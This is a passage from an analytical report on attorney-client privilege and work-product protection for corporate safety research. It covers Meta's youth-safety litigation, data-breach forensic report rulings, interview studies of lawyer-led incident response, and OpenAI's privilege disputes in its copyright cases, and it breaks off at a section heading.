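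The Chamber and NetChoice are right that "obfuscating" liability is too vague a test, because almost any good preventive advice would fail it. But their examples mostly concern sloppy or exaggerated language. A lawyer who asks a researcher to delete "this is negligence" is removing an opinion that the researcher had no basis to give. Removing an accurate passage because it shows what the company knew makes the document less informative, and Williams's description of the first two documents is closer to this kind of edit. Kang's account makes them look less serious, since the passage was in a proposal and apparently stayed there. A narrower rule, under which lawyers lose the privilege if they help a client destroy or hide accurate evidence, would protect the advice that the Chamber worries about losing. On the facts that Kang found, it would probably have protected these messages as well.

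In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition without choosing between these positions. The court said it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud (quoted in MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026). The denial left Williams's orders in place, but another judge in the District remains free to read the exception more narrowly than she did.

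### Jason Sattizahn and the Oakland trial

In August 2026 a federal jury in Oakland began hearing claims from a suit that 29 states had brought against Meta. The states wanted to call Jason Sattizahn to testify. He had worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, in his later years there as a virtual reality researcher, and had told Congress in 2025 that the company introduced policies to "manipulate, control, and erase data".

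Sattizahn had already testified in two state trials, according to MLex (2026). In New Mexico in February, he told the jury that a company lawyer assigned to him was present "at every single stage of research" and had the final word. In Tennessee on August 11, he said that Meta had asked him during a trip to Germany to delete data from surveys of families about child sexual exploitation. The New Mexico case ended with a $942 million penalty and an order that Meta change its platforms. He did not testify in Los Angeles, where Judge Carolyn Kuhl had limited what he could say about Meta's lawyers. That jury found Meta and Google liable to a young woman and awarded her $6 million, so a plaintiff could win such a case without his evidence.

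His account of the deletion request is more serious than anything in the four documents. If it is accurate, Meta asked him to destroy data, and even the California rulings would not protect that. But the account rests on one former employee's word, and it concerns virtual reality research, not the products at issue in Oakland.

Meta asked Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for an advance order barring questions about its lawyers' advice. The states replied that Meta had "embedded lawyers in its research process" and that a lawyer's presence did not shield ordinary business conduct from disclosure. At a hearing on August 20, Gonzalez Rogers would not let Sattizahn make broad claims about how Meta handled privilege, because he had not been senior and had not worked there long. She wanted specific instances of interference. She also said that one Meta lawyer had been wrong to claim privilege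 for an exchange with a researcher and should "go take an ethics course".

The next day she refused Meta's request for a blanket order and said she would rule on each communication separately. She applied the primary-purpose test and thought communications about ongoing research mainly served the business. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her as calling a lawyer's comments on such research "business advice" and "not protected". But she upheld the privilege for one exhibit, which she said consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion.

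Gonzalez Rogers also separated the legal advice from the research with a hypothetical. Suppose a researcher writes report "A", a lawyer tells the researcher in a privileged message to change it, and the company publishes the revised report as "A1". The message may stay private, but the researcher can still testify about what was in "A", unless the contents were themselves legal in nature. The jury could compare the two reports and draw its own conclusions about why they differ.

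Her approach, like Boyle's final ruling on the tobacco special projects, does not require plaintiffs to prove fraud, so it is easier on them than Williams's. But she made her remarks from the bench in the middle of a trial and had not yet applied them to most of the disputed communications. David Levine, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that the line between legal and business advice tends to be a "judgment call". A lawyer who says that a survey question will be quoted in a lawsuit is commenting on ongoing research, but also plainly on legal risk.

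Sattizahn does not appear to have testified in Oakland. The trial was due to resume on Monday, August 24, after a juror's illness, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that Tuesday, according to Fortune (2026). On Wednesday Meta and the states announced a settlement. Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies agreed to similar protections for young users, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The settlement, which needed a court's approval, left Gonzalez Rogers with no reason to rule on Sattizahn's evidence, and the jury reached no verdict.

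The settlement also covered the District's own suit, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026). That makes an ordinary appeal in the case unlikely. Such an appeal could have tested Williams's reasoning under a less demanding standard than mandamus.

### Research that lawyers shape before it is done

Suppose a company researcher drafts a survey that asks teenagers whether an app has made them think about harming themselves. A lawyer advises dropping the question because the answers could be used in a lawsuit, and the researcher drops it.

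Under the Los Angeles ruling, the lawyer's message stays private because it concerns the direction of future research. The plaintiffs can obtain the draft survey and tell the jury that the company removed the question, but they can't say that a lawyer recommended removing it. If the survey was part of the company's normal product research, Gonzalez Rogers might well have treated the message as business advice and let the jury see it. Under Williams's reasoning, the plaintiffs could also obtain the message if they showed probable cause that the lawyer was trying to obstruct a case.

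That last condition gives companies a reason to involve lawyers early. Williams relied on the fact that Meta was already facing the federal lawsuits when its lawyers gave the advice. It would be harder to argue that a lawyer was obstructing litigation if nobody had sued or seemed likely to. A company in that position also has less of a duty to keep its drafts, because the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable.

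A company worried about Gonzalez Rogers's approach might instead have its lawyers commission the research for a particular lawsuit, as Georgia-Pacific did. It could then claim work-product protection for the results, but it would have to give up most other uses of the research. If managers relied on the survey to redesign the app, a judge could decide that the company would have run it even without the lawsuit. If the company cited the results in its defence, it would invite the objection Andrias raised about the asbestos data.

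Kang relied on a comparison of earlier and later drafts as a protection, but that works only if someone wrote an earlier draft. If the lawyer objects at the first planning meeting, the researcher may never write down the question about self-harm. The researcher could still testify about wanting to ask it, at least in a court that followed Gonzalez Rogers. But the company would have no answers from teenagers to disclose, whichever judge was right about the privilege.

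## When do cybersecurity reports commissioned by lawyers stay privileged?

When hackers steal a company's customer records, the company often has a law firm hire the cybersecurity experts who investigate how the hackers got in. Customers then sue over the breach and request the experts' report, and the company withholds it as privileged.

Disputes over data breach reports are the closest comparison courts have tested for a safety evaluation that an AI developer runs through its lawyers. In these cases, lawyers commission technical work whose findings the company needs for its business but would rather keep from its opponents. The tobacco companies' lawyers, by contrast, mostly wanted scientists to publish the research the lawyers had chosen, and Meta's lawyers commented on research that employees had designed. Companies have one advantage in breach cases because a lawsuit is easy to foresee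 after a breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) concludes that companies cannot shield most of the security work they do before a breach.

Later judges and law firms repeatedly cite five rulings from 2015 to 2021. In all five cases, an outside law firm hired the investigators, alone or jointly.

| Case | Who hired the investigators | Who paid | Who received the findings | What the findings were for | Result |
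|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Outside counsel hired a Verizon team | Not stated in the ruling | Target's lawyers | Legal advice and defending lawsuits | Protected |
| Experian (2017) | Jones Day hired Mandiant | Not stated in the ruling | Jones Day, in-house counsel and, in redacted form, a client's lawyers | Legal strategy | Protected |
| Capital One (2020) | The bank and Debevoise & Plimpton hired Mandiant | The bank, first from business budgets and later from its legal budget | Lawyers, the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm | Business, regulatory and legal purposes | Disclosed |
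| Clark Hill (2021) | Musick, Peeler & Garrett hired Duff & Phelps | Not stated in the ruling | Lawyers, firm leaders, IT staff and the FBI | Investigation, repairs and litigation | Disclosed |
| Rutter's (2021) | BakerHostetler hired Kroll | Rutter's, directly | Rutter's | Finding out whether hackers had reached its data | Disclosed |

### Target and Experian

Customers sued Target, a retailer, almost as soon as it announced its breach. In January 2014 the company set up a task force to help its lawyers advise and defend it, and its outside counsel hired a team from Verizon. A separate Verizon team investigated the same breach for several credit card brands. According to a sworn statement, the two teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation. Target also made its own ordinary inquiries, and it described the whole arrangement as a two-track investigation, one for business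 purposes and one for the lawyers.

In *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), a group of financial institutions argued that Target would have had to investigate anyway to repair its systems and reassure customers. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes read a selection of the disputed documents and upheld most of Target's claims of privilege over them. He accepted the chief legal officer's sworn account that the task force was informing lawyers, not repairing the breach. The plaintiffs also had little need for the lawyers' material, because Target had already given them forensic images (exact copies of data) and the other Verizon team's report. Keyes did order Target to produce its chief executive's email updates to the board, since they contained no legal advice and nothing showed that he had written them because of a lawsuit.

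Experian, a credit-reporting company, discovered a data breach in September 2015 and immediately retained the law firm Jones Day, which hired the cybersecurity firm Mandiant. The first lawsuit came the day after Experian announced the breach, and more than 40 others followed. The plaintiffs pointed out that both the law and Experian's contract with T-Mobile, a client, required it to investigate. In *In re Experian Data Breach Litigation* (2017), Judge Andrew Guilford agreed that Experian had this duty but still protected Mandiant's report as work product.

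Guilford relied heavily on the fact that Experian's incident response team had not received the full report. He reasoned that the company would have given it to that team if it had been more useful for repairs than for the lawsuit. The plaintiffs could also obtain the same server copies that Mandiant had studied and hire their own expert. The expense was not enough to overcome the protection. Experian's lawyers did not waive the protection by giving T-Mobile's lawyers a redacted copy under a joint defence agreement.

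Guilford's inference is sensible, but he did not identify any other report that Experian's engineers had used to understand the breach, although the plaintiffs said the company had hired Mandiant because its own experts lacked the resources. Target, by contrast, could show what its business had relied on instead.

### Capital One, Clark Hill and Rutter's

Capital One's 2019 breach exposed data on about 100 million people. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after discovering it, and together they engaged Mandiant to work at the firm's direction. But Capital One already had Mandiant on retainer. ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action* describes an existing agreement for 285 hours of work with the same scope as the new one.

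In May 2020 a magistrate judge accepted that litigation had been likely but found that Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without it. The report had many readers outside the legal team, including about 50 employees and four regulators (Willkie, 2020). In June the district judge upheld the order to produce the report, asking whether litigation had been its "driving force" (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report*, 2020).

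Hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill in September 2017, and Guo Wengui, a former client, sued after his confidential information became public. The firm tried to rely on *Target*, saying that its usual security vendor, eSentire, had investigated for business purposes while Duff & Phelps, a consultancy, worked only for the lawyers. Judge James Boasberg read the Duff & Phelps report privately and found little support for this account (*Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, 2021).

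There was no evidence that eSentire had produced any findings, or had worked on the attack after September 14. Duff & Phelps arrived that night, when the attack might still have been under way, and its staff were called "the incident response team" in an internal email. To avoid answering Guo's written questions about the facts, Clark Hill had also said that its understanding of the attack was "based solely" on what outside lawyers and their consultants had told it. Boasberg treated this as evidence that eSentire had made no separate inquiry.

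Clark Hill's claim to attorney-client privilege also failed. The firm relied on the interpreter analogy from *Kovel*, which extends the privilege to an expert who helps a lawyer understand the client. Boasberg concluded that Clark Hill had really wanted Duff & Phelps's cybersecurity expertise. The report contained pages of specific advice on tightening Clark Hill's security, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

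Magistrate Judge Karoline Mehalchick of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ordered Rutter's, a convenience-store chain, to disclose a report by the investigations company Kroll in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021). Rutter's had received two security alerts on May 29, 2019, and hired the law firm BakerHostetler that day to advise on whether it had to notify anyone. BakerHostetler hired Kroll the next day. Rutter's vice president of technology, who had signed the contract with Kroll, testified that he had not been contemplating lawsuits and that Kroll would have done the work regardless. He also said in a written declaration that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of litigation or the legal duty to notify people. Mehalchick gave this little weight because a duty to notify people is not litigation.

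His testimony was probably enough to defeat the claim. Another of Mehalchick's reasons is less convincing. Kroll agreed in its contract to determine *whether* anyone had compromised the data. She inferred from this that Rutter's could not yet have believed a lawsuit would follow. But a company can reasonably expect to be sued if an investigation confirms its fears. Under her reasoning, honestly describing what investigators do not yet know could count against the company.

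### Would someone have written the report anyway?

The court has to decide whether the investigators would have written a substantially similar report about the same breach if there had been no prospect of litigation. In each of these cases, the plaintiffs argued that the company would have investigated with or without a lawsuit. That is nearly always true, so it cannot settle whether the report is privileged.

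Federal courts word this test differently. Under the Ninth Circuit's version, which Guilford applied to Experian, litigation need not be the main reason for the report. The *Capital One* court required litigation to be the driving force behind the report, and Mehalchick required it to be the "primary motivating purpose". Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* criticises the *Capital One* approach as in tension with *Experian* and with the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the defence contractor KBR. The firm argues that a report deserves protection if preparing for litigation was a key reason for it.

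These differences matter, but companies have also won and lost under the same test. Later in 2017 a federal court in Oregon, also in the Ninth Circuit, ruled against the health insurer Premera Blue Cross. Premera itself had hired Mandiant, and its lawyers took over supervision of the investigation partway through. Locke Lord (2017) quotes the court's finding that the scope of the work did not change, so the change of supervisor was not enough for privilege. Boasberg ruled against Clark Hill even though his court was bound by the KBR ruling, which requires only that legal advice be one of the significant purposes of an investigation. KBR's investigators had gathered facts so that lawyers could advise the company, while Duff & Phelps gave its own advice.

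Contracts from before the breach are often the best evidence of what a company would have ordered anyway. Dominion Dental, an insurer, had almost identical agreements with Mandiant before and after its breach, apart from small additions such as "if requested by Counsel". A federal court in Virginia thought the new language had been added to shield documents, and ordered disclosure in 2019. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) calls this a Catch-22, because a vendor that already knows a company's systems can respond faster to an attack, but hiring one in advance can weaken the privilege claim. Debevoise has an interest in the question, since it was Capital One's law firm, but the trade-off is real. Using an existing vendor does not always defeat the claim. Mandiant had worked for Experian in 2013, and Guilford treated the two jobs as separate, though he did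 not say that the earlier report was privileged.

### Were there really two investigations?

A two-track investigation helps a claim of privilege because, if the business learned what it needed from its own inquiry, the lawyers' inquiry probably had another purpose. Boasberg distinguished *Target* from Clark Hill's case partly on this ground, without deciding whether *Target* was correct.

The tracks also have to produce separate work. *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, from Morrison Foerster, describes a 2023 ruling against American Medical Collection Agency, whose investigators had written both a full report and a shorter one. The company waived work-product protection for the full report by disclosing the shorter one, which revealed the investigation's goals, methods and findings.

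In principle, even a successful two-track investigation therefore gives plaintiffs one real report, but a company may try to put as little as possible in it. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* advises companies to leave analysis and interpretation out of the business report. It also advises that staff discuss the effects of the attack and next steps only orally until the findings are firm, and then record them in the lawyers' report or a privileged letter.

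This advice could backfire. Keyes protected the lawyers' material in *Target* partly because the plaintiffs could learn how the breach happened from the other Verizon report and the forensic images. If a business report leaves out the explanation, plaintiffs have a better argument that they need the lawyers' version. A judge might also conclude that the company's engineers must have used the lawyers' report to repair its systems, since the business report contained no analysis.

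### Who read the report, and what was in it?

Sharing a report widely can waive the protection, but judges more often count it against a company as evidence of why the company wanted the report. Capital One's report went to Debevoise first, as lawyers usually recommend, but sharing it more widely afterward still hurt the bank's case. Boasberg did not need to decide whether Clark Hill had waived attorney-client privilege by giving its report to the FBI, because he had already found that the privilege did not apply.

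Many judges count repair advice against privilege because engineers need it more than lawyers do, but it is not decisive. In 2021 a federal court in Maryland protected documents that IBM had prepared after a breach at Marriott, including a report with security recommendations. The court found that Marriott's lawyers had engaged IBM to help with a "precise, limited problem", which was how to respond to regulators and expected litigation. Leaving out recommendations does not guarantee protection, since most companies would want a purely factual account of a breach anyway.

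Who paid the investigators matters less, and a company can easily change this. The *Capital One* court noted that the bank had first recorded Mandiant's retainer as a "business critical" expense. Mehalchick mentioned that Rutter's had paid Kroll directly, but drew no explicit conclusion from it. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that his firm now sometimes pays the investigators itself with money the client has given it, which doesn't show what the client wanted from the investigation.

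### Newer rulings, and Medibank in Australia

Recent American decisions have mostly followed the same reasoning. In August 2024 a federal court in New Jersey ordered Samsung to produce a report of technical findings from a breach investigation and slides updating the company on the investigation, partly because Samsung had been closely involved in the work and had shared the analysis widely. The court let Samsung withhold a memorandum that the investigators had written at its lawyers' direction and that contained the lawyers' own thinking. This sensibly gave the plaintiffs the technical findings without the legal assessment.

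In March 2025, ruling on reports about a breach at the mortgage company Lakeview Loan Servicing, a federal court in Florida held that reports prepared primarily to meet regulatory obligations, not to prepare for litigation, are not privileged. Companies in regulated industries may have difficulty avoiding this rule, because regulators often require an investigation whether or not anyone sues. The Samsung ruling is still the newest decision in Debevoise's May 2026 overview. The firm says courts have "increasingly chipped away" at protection for these reports.

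The Federal Court of Australia reached a similar result in *McClure v. Medibank* in 2025, under a stricter test that requires legal advice to be the dominant purpose of a document. Medibank, a health insurer, had suffered a breach in 2022 that affected millions of customers. The court ordered it to produce three reports by the consultancy Deloitte but protected other reports that lawyers had commissioned for legal strategy and for negotiations with the hackers.

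Medibank's own statements did much to weaken its privilege claim. According to Baker Donelson, the company had told investors and the public that Deloitte's review was about protecting customers and good governance. It had also told regulators that the review would make a separate investigation by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority unnecessary. Deloitte reported to the board and executives, not to outside counsel. The court accepted that legal advice was one purpose of the reports, but not the dominant one. It also held that Medibank had waived privilege by publicly discussing Deloitte's recommendations and carrying them out. Under the looser American standard from the KBR case, Medibank would have had a better argument about purpose, but the waiver would still have hurt its claim.

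### Form or purpose?

Hiring investigators through outside counsel is close to a minimum requirement for protection, but it is not enough on its own. All five companies in the leading cases did it and three lost, so it can't have decided the outcomes. Document labels and contract statements helped only when they matched what people had actually done.

The steps that worked changed how the company could use the report. Experian kept the full version from the people responding to the attack, and Target had another inquiry to rely on. These steps are formal too, in that a lawyer can plan them in advance. The district judge in *Capital One* suggested using "different vendors, different scopes of work and/or different investigation teams". But such steps cost money or deprive engineers of useful information, so taking them is some evidence that the company wanted the report mainly for its lawyers.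 Schwarcz and his colleagues argue that lawyers' efforts to obtain legal protection can weaken security.

A company therefore has a fairly good chance of protecting a report it uses only for legal work, but a poor one if the report is also its main explanation of what went wrong. Experian's win is the hardest to fit into this pattern. Boasberg would probably have asked Experian to show what its engineers had used instead of the report, and the company might have lost. Schwarcz and his colleagues think courts have reached seemingly inconsistent results in similar cases, and even sophisticated lawyers cannot always predict the outcome.

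### Disputes that never produce a ruling

McGuireWoods (2021) wrote that only a handful of companies had succeeded in claiming work-product protection for a breach investigation. That count reflects published decisions, so it doesn't show how likely a given report is to stay private. Schwarcz and colleagues cite an industry guide that counted more than 4,000 incidents in which lawyers coordinated the response in 2018 alone, while the rulings that lawyers regularly discuss number perhaps a dozen or so over a decade.

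Published rulings are a reasonable guide to what persuades judges, but they cannot be used to estimate how often companies keep these reports private. A judge rules on privilege only if someone sues, the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs learn that a report exists, and neither side concedes. Many cases settle first, and some investigations leave no written report. Plaintiffs may not challenge strong privilege claims, which would make companies look less successful than they are. Companies may hand over reports when their claims are weak, which would have the opposite effect.

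## What does working under privilege do to safety work?

The best direct evidence of how the hope of privilege changes a breach investigation while it is under way comes from interviews with the people who run these investigations. Rulings on breach reports reveal little about this. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) appear to analyse the same interviews in *Lessons Lost*: 28 with lawyers, 20 with technical investigators, 16 with insurance staff and five with others, including regulators. The papers also share three authors and several quotations, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

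Working under privilege affects a large part of the cybersecurity industry. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside counsel directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

### Fewer reports and recommendations

About half of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and his colleagues questioned about their advice said they normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases. A lawyer recalled writing reports about 75% of the time before the *Capital One* ruling and going without them at least 75% of the time since. These percentages are individuals' estimates of their own work, not industry averages.

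Another lawyer explained that plaintiffs fight hard for a report, so "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" Avoiding a written report does not depend on privilege. In the 1960s, R.J. Reynolds told a scientist not to write a final report.

The worst findings were the least likely to be written down, which would leave a company with its best records on the least serious failures. Several lawyers said they would probably not ask for a report if a client's security had been extremely poor. One ordered a full report only when the hackers had taken no personal information and the breach had affected nobody, because no one would ever demand to see it.

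Even when investigators did write a report, lawyers often kept recommendations out of it. One lawyer worried that a client would carry out three of nine suggested repairs and then suffer another breach that one of the other six would have prevented. Some lawyers also dismissed the recommendations as boilerplate or sales pitches. Some investigators do earn extra money by selling security products to the companies they investigate, but leaving out every recommendation removes the useful ones too.

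Lawyers also edited the wording. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Some of this caution was reasonable. One preliminary report accused a company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", and in another case a chief executive immediately blamed the breach on the IT director's computer, but timestamps later proved him wrong. However, a former investigator described two or three days of argument over whether he could write that a particular server was vulnerable, which was a factual finding the company's engineers needed to know.

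Similar advice was still circulating in 2025. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, the blogger Dissent (2025) reports that two lawyers at Greenberg Traurig told companies to assume that privilege would not cover communications with investigators and to give substantive updates by phone where possible.

### Fewer readers

Most of the lawyers limited important discussions to a small group of decision-makers at the client. The employees who knew the network best often joined a call, supplied the information investigators needed and then had to leave. Most lawyers let investigators contact technical staff directly about practical matters, such as access to logs, but wanted to be present for any discussion of what had gone wrong. One investigator said some evidence might disappear while a request passed through the lawyers.

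Lawyers often passed on the findings orally or in their own memos. Investigators compared this to the game of telephone, because lawyers made mistakes or left things out. One said he could not read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Without a written report, IT managers also had less to show executives when asking for money to fix the problems.

Most of the lawyers disagreed that this did harm. A majority thought clients were just as likely to act on oral recommendations as on written ones, though a sizeable minority did not. One outside lawyer had presented recommendations to a client's board, which may have helped the engineers more than sending a report to the IT department would have.

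Insurers could learn which precautions work by comparing many breaches, but they received very little in writing. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in less than 5% of claims. A broker said that lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter overhauled how the company judged that risk, working from personal understanding, "not from real data".

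Some regulators had almost stopped asking for reports. One regulator said that most of the time nobody had written a report, "and that's a shame". But a state insurance regulator could usually get information from insurers that had suffered breaches, because it could threaten to revoke their licences.

### How insurers give lawyers more control

*Lessons Lost* combines the interviews with data on business relationships. In the first stage, the researchers held 29 interviews and collected the lists of approved law firms and investigators that 24 insurers had published in 2020, then did the same with the lists in 2022. They drew up 12 general statements about how the market worked and invited practitioners to challenge them in an online workshop. Of the 61 viewers, 17 commented, and the researchers dropped one statement as a result. The second stage was 40 interviews, 23 of them with lawyers,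 about the advice lawyers gave. The lawyers indicated they would not join a workshop, so the researchers sent them a written summary to check.

A company with cyber insurance typically reports a breach by calling its insurer's hotline. A law firm usually answers and recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. Four law firms, 6% of those on the insurers' lists, held 38% of the relationships between law firms and insurers. The leading firm worked with 80% of the insurers. Insurers typically got a discount of about 30% from investigators and relied on the lawyers to supervise them.

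An investigator who annoys one of these law firms can therefore lose much future work. One investigator called "the breach coach", the lawyer coordinating the response, "the most important client". Others were wary of suggesting tests that the lawyer had not requested. This pressure could narrow an investigation even if nobody told investigators to avoid a subject.

Low fees may also help explain the missing reports, because writing a thorough one takes hours of paid work. Woods and his colleagues nevertheless think cyber insurance has improved planning for breaches, especially for companies that would otherwise have had no plan. They found it harder to judge the overall effect of putting lawyers in charge, because lawyers also manage the project and advise on whom the company must notify.

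### Protecting a report or using it

Suppose investigators trace a breach to an outdated server and propose nine repairs. Judges often count repair advice and wide circulation of a report against a privilege claim, so the company's lawyer removes the repairs from the report and briefs only the IT director, by phone.

The lawyer has also hired a new security firm instead of the company's usual one, and the new firm must learn the network while the hackers may still be inside. A year later the IT director has left, and her successor cannot find out what the nine repairs were or whether anyone made them.

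Each decision somewhat strengthens the privilege claim but makes it harder to repair the network or learn from the breach. The conflict is hard to avoid because courts judge why a company wanted a report by how the company used it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consult outside counsel before using an investigative report for anything other than litigation. Under that advice, engineers might need a lawyer's permission to use the best account of their network's weaknesses.

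A two-track investigation could ease the conflict by giving engineers their own report. In the cases Greenwald reviewed, the companies that kept their protection had set up two separate workstreams (*Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*, 2025). But nobody Schwarcz and his colleagues interviewed endorsed this as a way to strengthen privilege, and lawyers mostly considered it too expensive. Running one investigation and restricting who learns the results costs less.

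Those restrictions have drawbacks in every investigation that uses them, but most breaches never lead to a lawsuit. Schwarcz and his colleagues conclude that lawyers often give too much weight to confidentiality, particularly at firms that handle many small breaches for insurers. Companies can often tell early whether a lawsuit is likely from the number of records involved and whether those records contain financial information. So a lawyer could allow a full report when a lawsuit is unlikely, as a few of those interviewed did.

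### Would companies investigate less without confidentiality?

Lawyers who defend these practices say that confidentiality makes people more candid. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* says the goal is "not to hide adverse facts" but to allow frank legal analysis. A stronger version of the argument is that companies will order fewer tests, and their staff will write less down, if opponents can obtain every finding. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) raised the possibility that weak protection discourages security audits in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine*.

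Security testing before a breach offers a partial check on this argument, because privilege rarely covers it. Testing an AI model before release is similar, since the developer is also looking for problems before anyone has a reason to sue. Most interviewees thought the risk of disclosure deterred few companies from security testing. One lawyer said that an assessment is unlikely to identify the weakness that later causes a breach, and that the improvement in security outweighs the risk that it will. Other lawyers worried that some clients did hold back from testing.

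Lawyers softened what the testers wrote. One removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language" from security assessments before clients saw them. Another received an assessment full of red warnings and told the testers to leave it as a draft. Woods and his colleagues describe most such changes as superficial. But one lawyer said that particularly negative assessments never reached clients, so those companies did not get the results they most needed.

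The interviews therefore suggest that weak protection makes people write less or more cautiously, but they give little evidence that companies test less. The decline in written reports after *Capital One* fits this pattern. Stronger protection might well bring some reports back, but it would help engineers less if a company could still lose the protection by letting them read the reports.

The evidence on testing is limited, however, because the people interviewed would mostly have met companies that had gone ahead with it. A company that decides against a security test has no reason to hire an outside lawyer or investigator for it. In-house lawyers might know of tests their companies decided not to run, but the researchers did not interview any in-house general counsel.

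The risk of disclosure may also have grown since 2022. In Inside Cybersecurity's *Industry lawyer* (2024), a lawyer describes "extreme efforts" by plaintiffs and regulators to obtain documents, including assessments from before a breach. If companies have noticed, they may now be more reluctant to test.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

The interviews are good evidence that lawyers give this advice, because many lawyers described giving it themselves. They are weaker evidence of how common the advice is, because participants chose whether to take part and the researchers did not record how many people they had invited. The researchers did reach 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two insurers.

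The evidence of harm to security is weaker still. Woods and his colleagues list no engineer at a hacked company among their participants' roles, so the claim that engineers learned less comes from other people. The investigators, who complained most, may earn more when clients want full reports and follow-up work. The lawyers who saw little harm were defending their own methods. Woods and his colleagues doubted that participants could reliably isolate the effects of legal advice, and suggested that future researchers measure outcomes such as how long companies take to contain a breach.

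Such a study would also need to compare lawyer-led investigations with actual investigations that lawyers did not lead. Security teams often fail to find the root cause of a breach or share what they learn even without lawyers in charge, so a comparison with the ideal in a technical manual would exaggerate the lawyers' effect.

Britain might offer a better comparison. Woods told The Stack that the most extreme American practices were much less common there, because lawsuits over breaches matter less. But British lawyers give milder versions of the same advice. Burges Salmon's *Shielding your cyber response* advises companies not to forward privileged emails beyond the incident team unless strictly necessary, and to keep speculation out of informal messages. If British companies contained similar breaches faster, or carried out more of the recommended repairs, that would be some evidence that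 the American approach does harm.

No later study appears to have measured this. RUSI's *‘Your Data is Stolen and Encrypted’*, a British study of ransomware victims, found that outside legal and technical services could provide critical help or waste time. That finding covers outside services in general and does not isolate the effect of privilege.

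## What have AI developers tried to keep privileged?

OpenAI has fought over privilege at length in a group of copyright lawsuits in New York. These disputes are only indirect evidence about safety testing, because the authors and news publishers suing OpenAI want to know how it acquired their work and whether it knew it was breaking the law, not whether its models are dangerous. But OpenAI's lawyers had worked closely with its engineers, and the disputed documents included a record of a model's outputs and messages about "model safety and training".

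Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the cases, ruled on a batch of these documents on October 1, 2025. She rejected most of OpenAI's claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

### What counted as legal advice

One document was a spreadsheet of prompts and an AI model's responses. OpenAI said that its employees and lawyers had written the prompts after in-house counsel advised them to "collaborate and communicate regarding copyright compliance measures for product outputs". It said the spreadsheet therefore included requests for legal advice.

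In *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, Phil Favro, a lawyer who serves as a special master in discovery disputes, explains why Wang disagreed. The spreadsheet had no label marking it as privileged or confidential, and no in-house lawyer had written in it. Two entries suggested contacting a lawyer, but that was not enough to make it privileged. Wang considered it a business document, even though lawyers had been involved in making it.

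The spreadsheet is the closest thing in these rulings to a safety evaluation, because evaluators also give a model prompts and record what it does. Favro describes only a claim of attorney-client privilege. OpenAI might have had a better claim to work-product protection if it had made the spreadsheet because it expected a particular lawsuit.

OpenAI had also redacted emails and Slack messages. In one exchange, employees discussed technical problems with certain models and the risks involved. Wang found that several of the redacted messages neither contained earlier legal advice nor applied "legal principles to past or future conduct". In another exchange, about model safety and training, employees considered ignoring legal advice and asked whether the lawyers had answered a question, but did not describe the advice or the question. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce these messages too. A plaintiff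 might value them more than the advice itself, because they would show a jury that employees had considered ignoring their lawyers.

Wang upheld three of OpenAI's redactions, one in an email string about training models and two in the Slack exchanges, because they covered employees' records of what the lawyers advised. The privilege applied even though the subject was technical, and a lawyer's concerns about a model's safety could stay private.

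OpenAI wanted to withhold an entire Slack channel, which it said it had set up at its general counsel's direction for seeking and giving legal advice. Wang took the same approach here, judging each message separately as she would have judged emails, and found some privileged and others not.

One of OpenAI's weakest claims concerned Slack messages about deleting material from Library Genesis, or LibGen, an online library of pirated books. OpenAI had withheld all of them. *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes Wang's finding that most of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". A lawyer's only part in the conversation was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", which hid its purpose. Wang held that the channel's name was not privileged either.

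Favro advises companies to label privileged documents when they create them and to add a sentence explaining each document's legal purpose. This would have removed one of Wang's objections to the spreadsheet, but it would not have helped protect messages in which engineers discussed only engineering with each other.

### Two deleted book datasets

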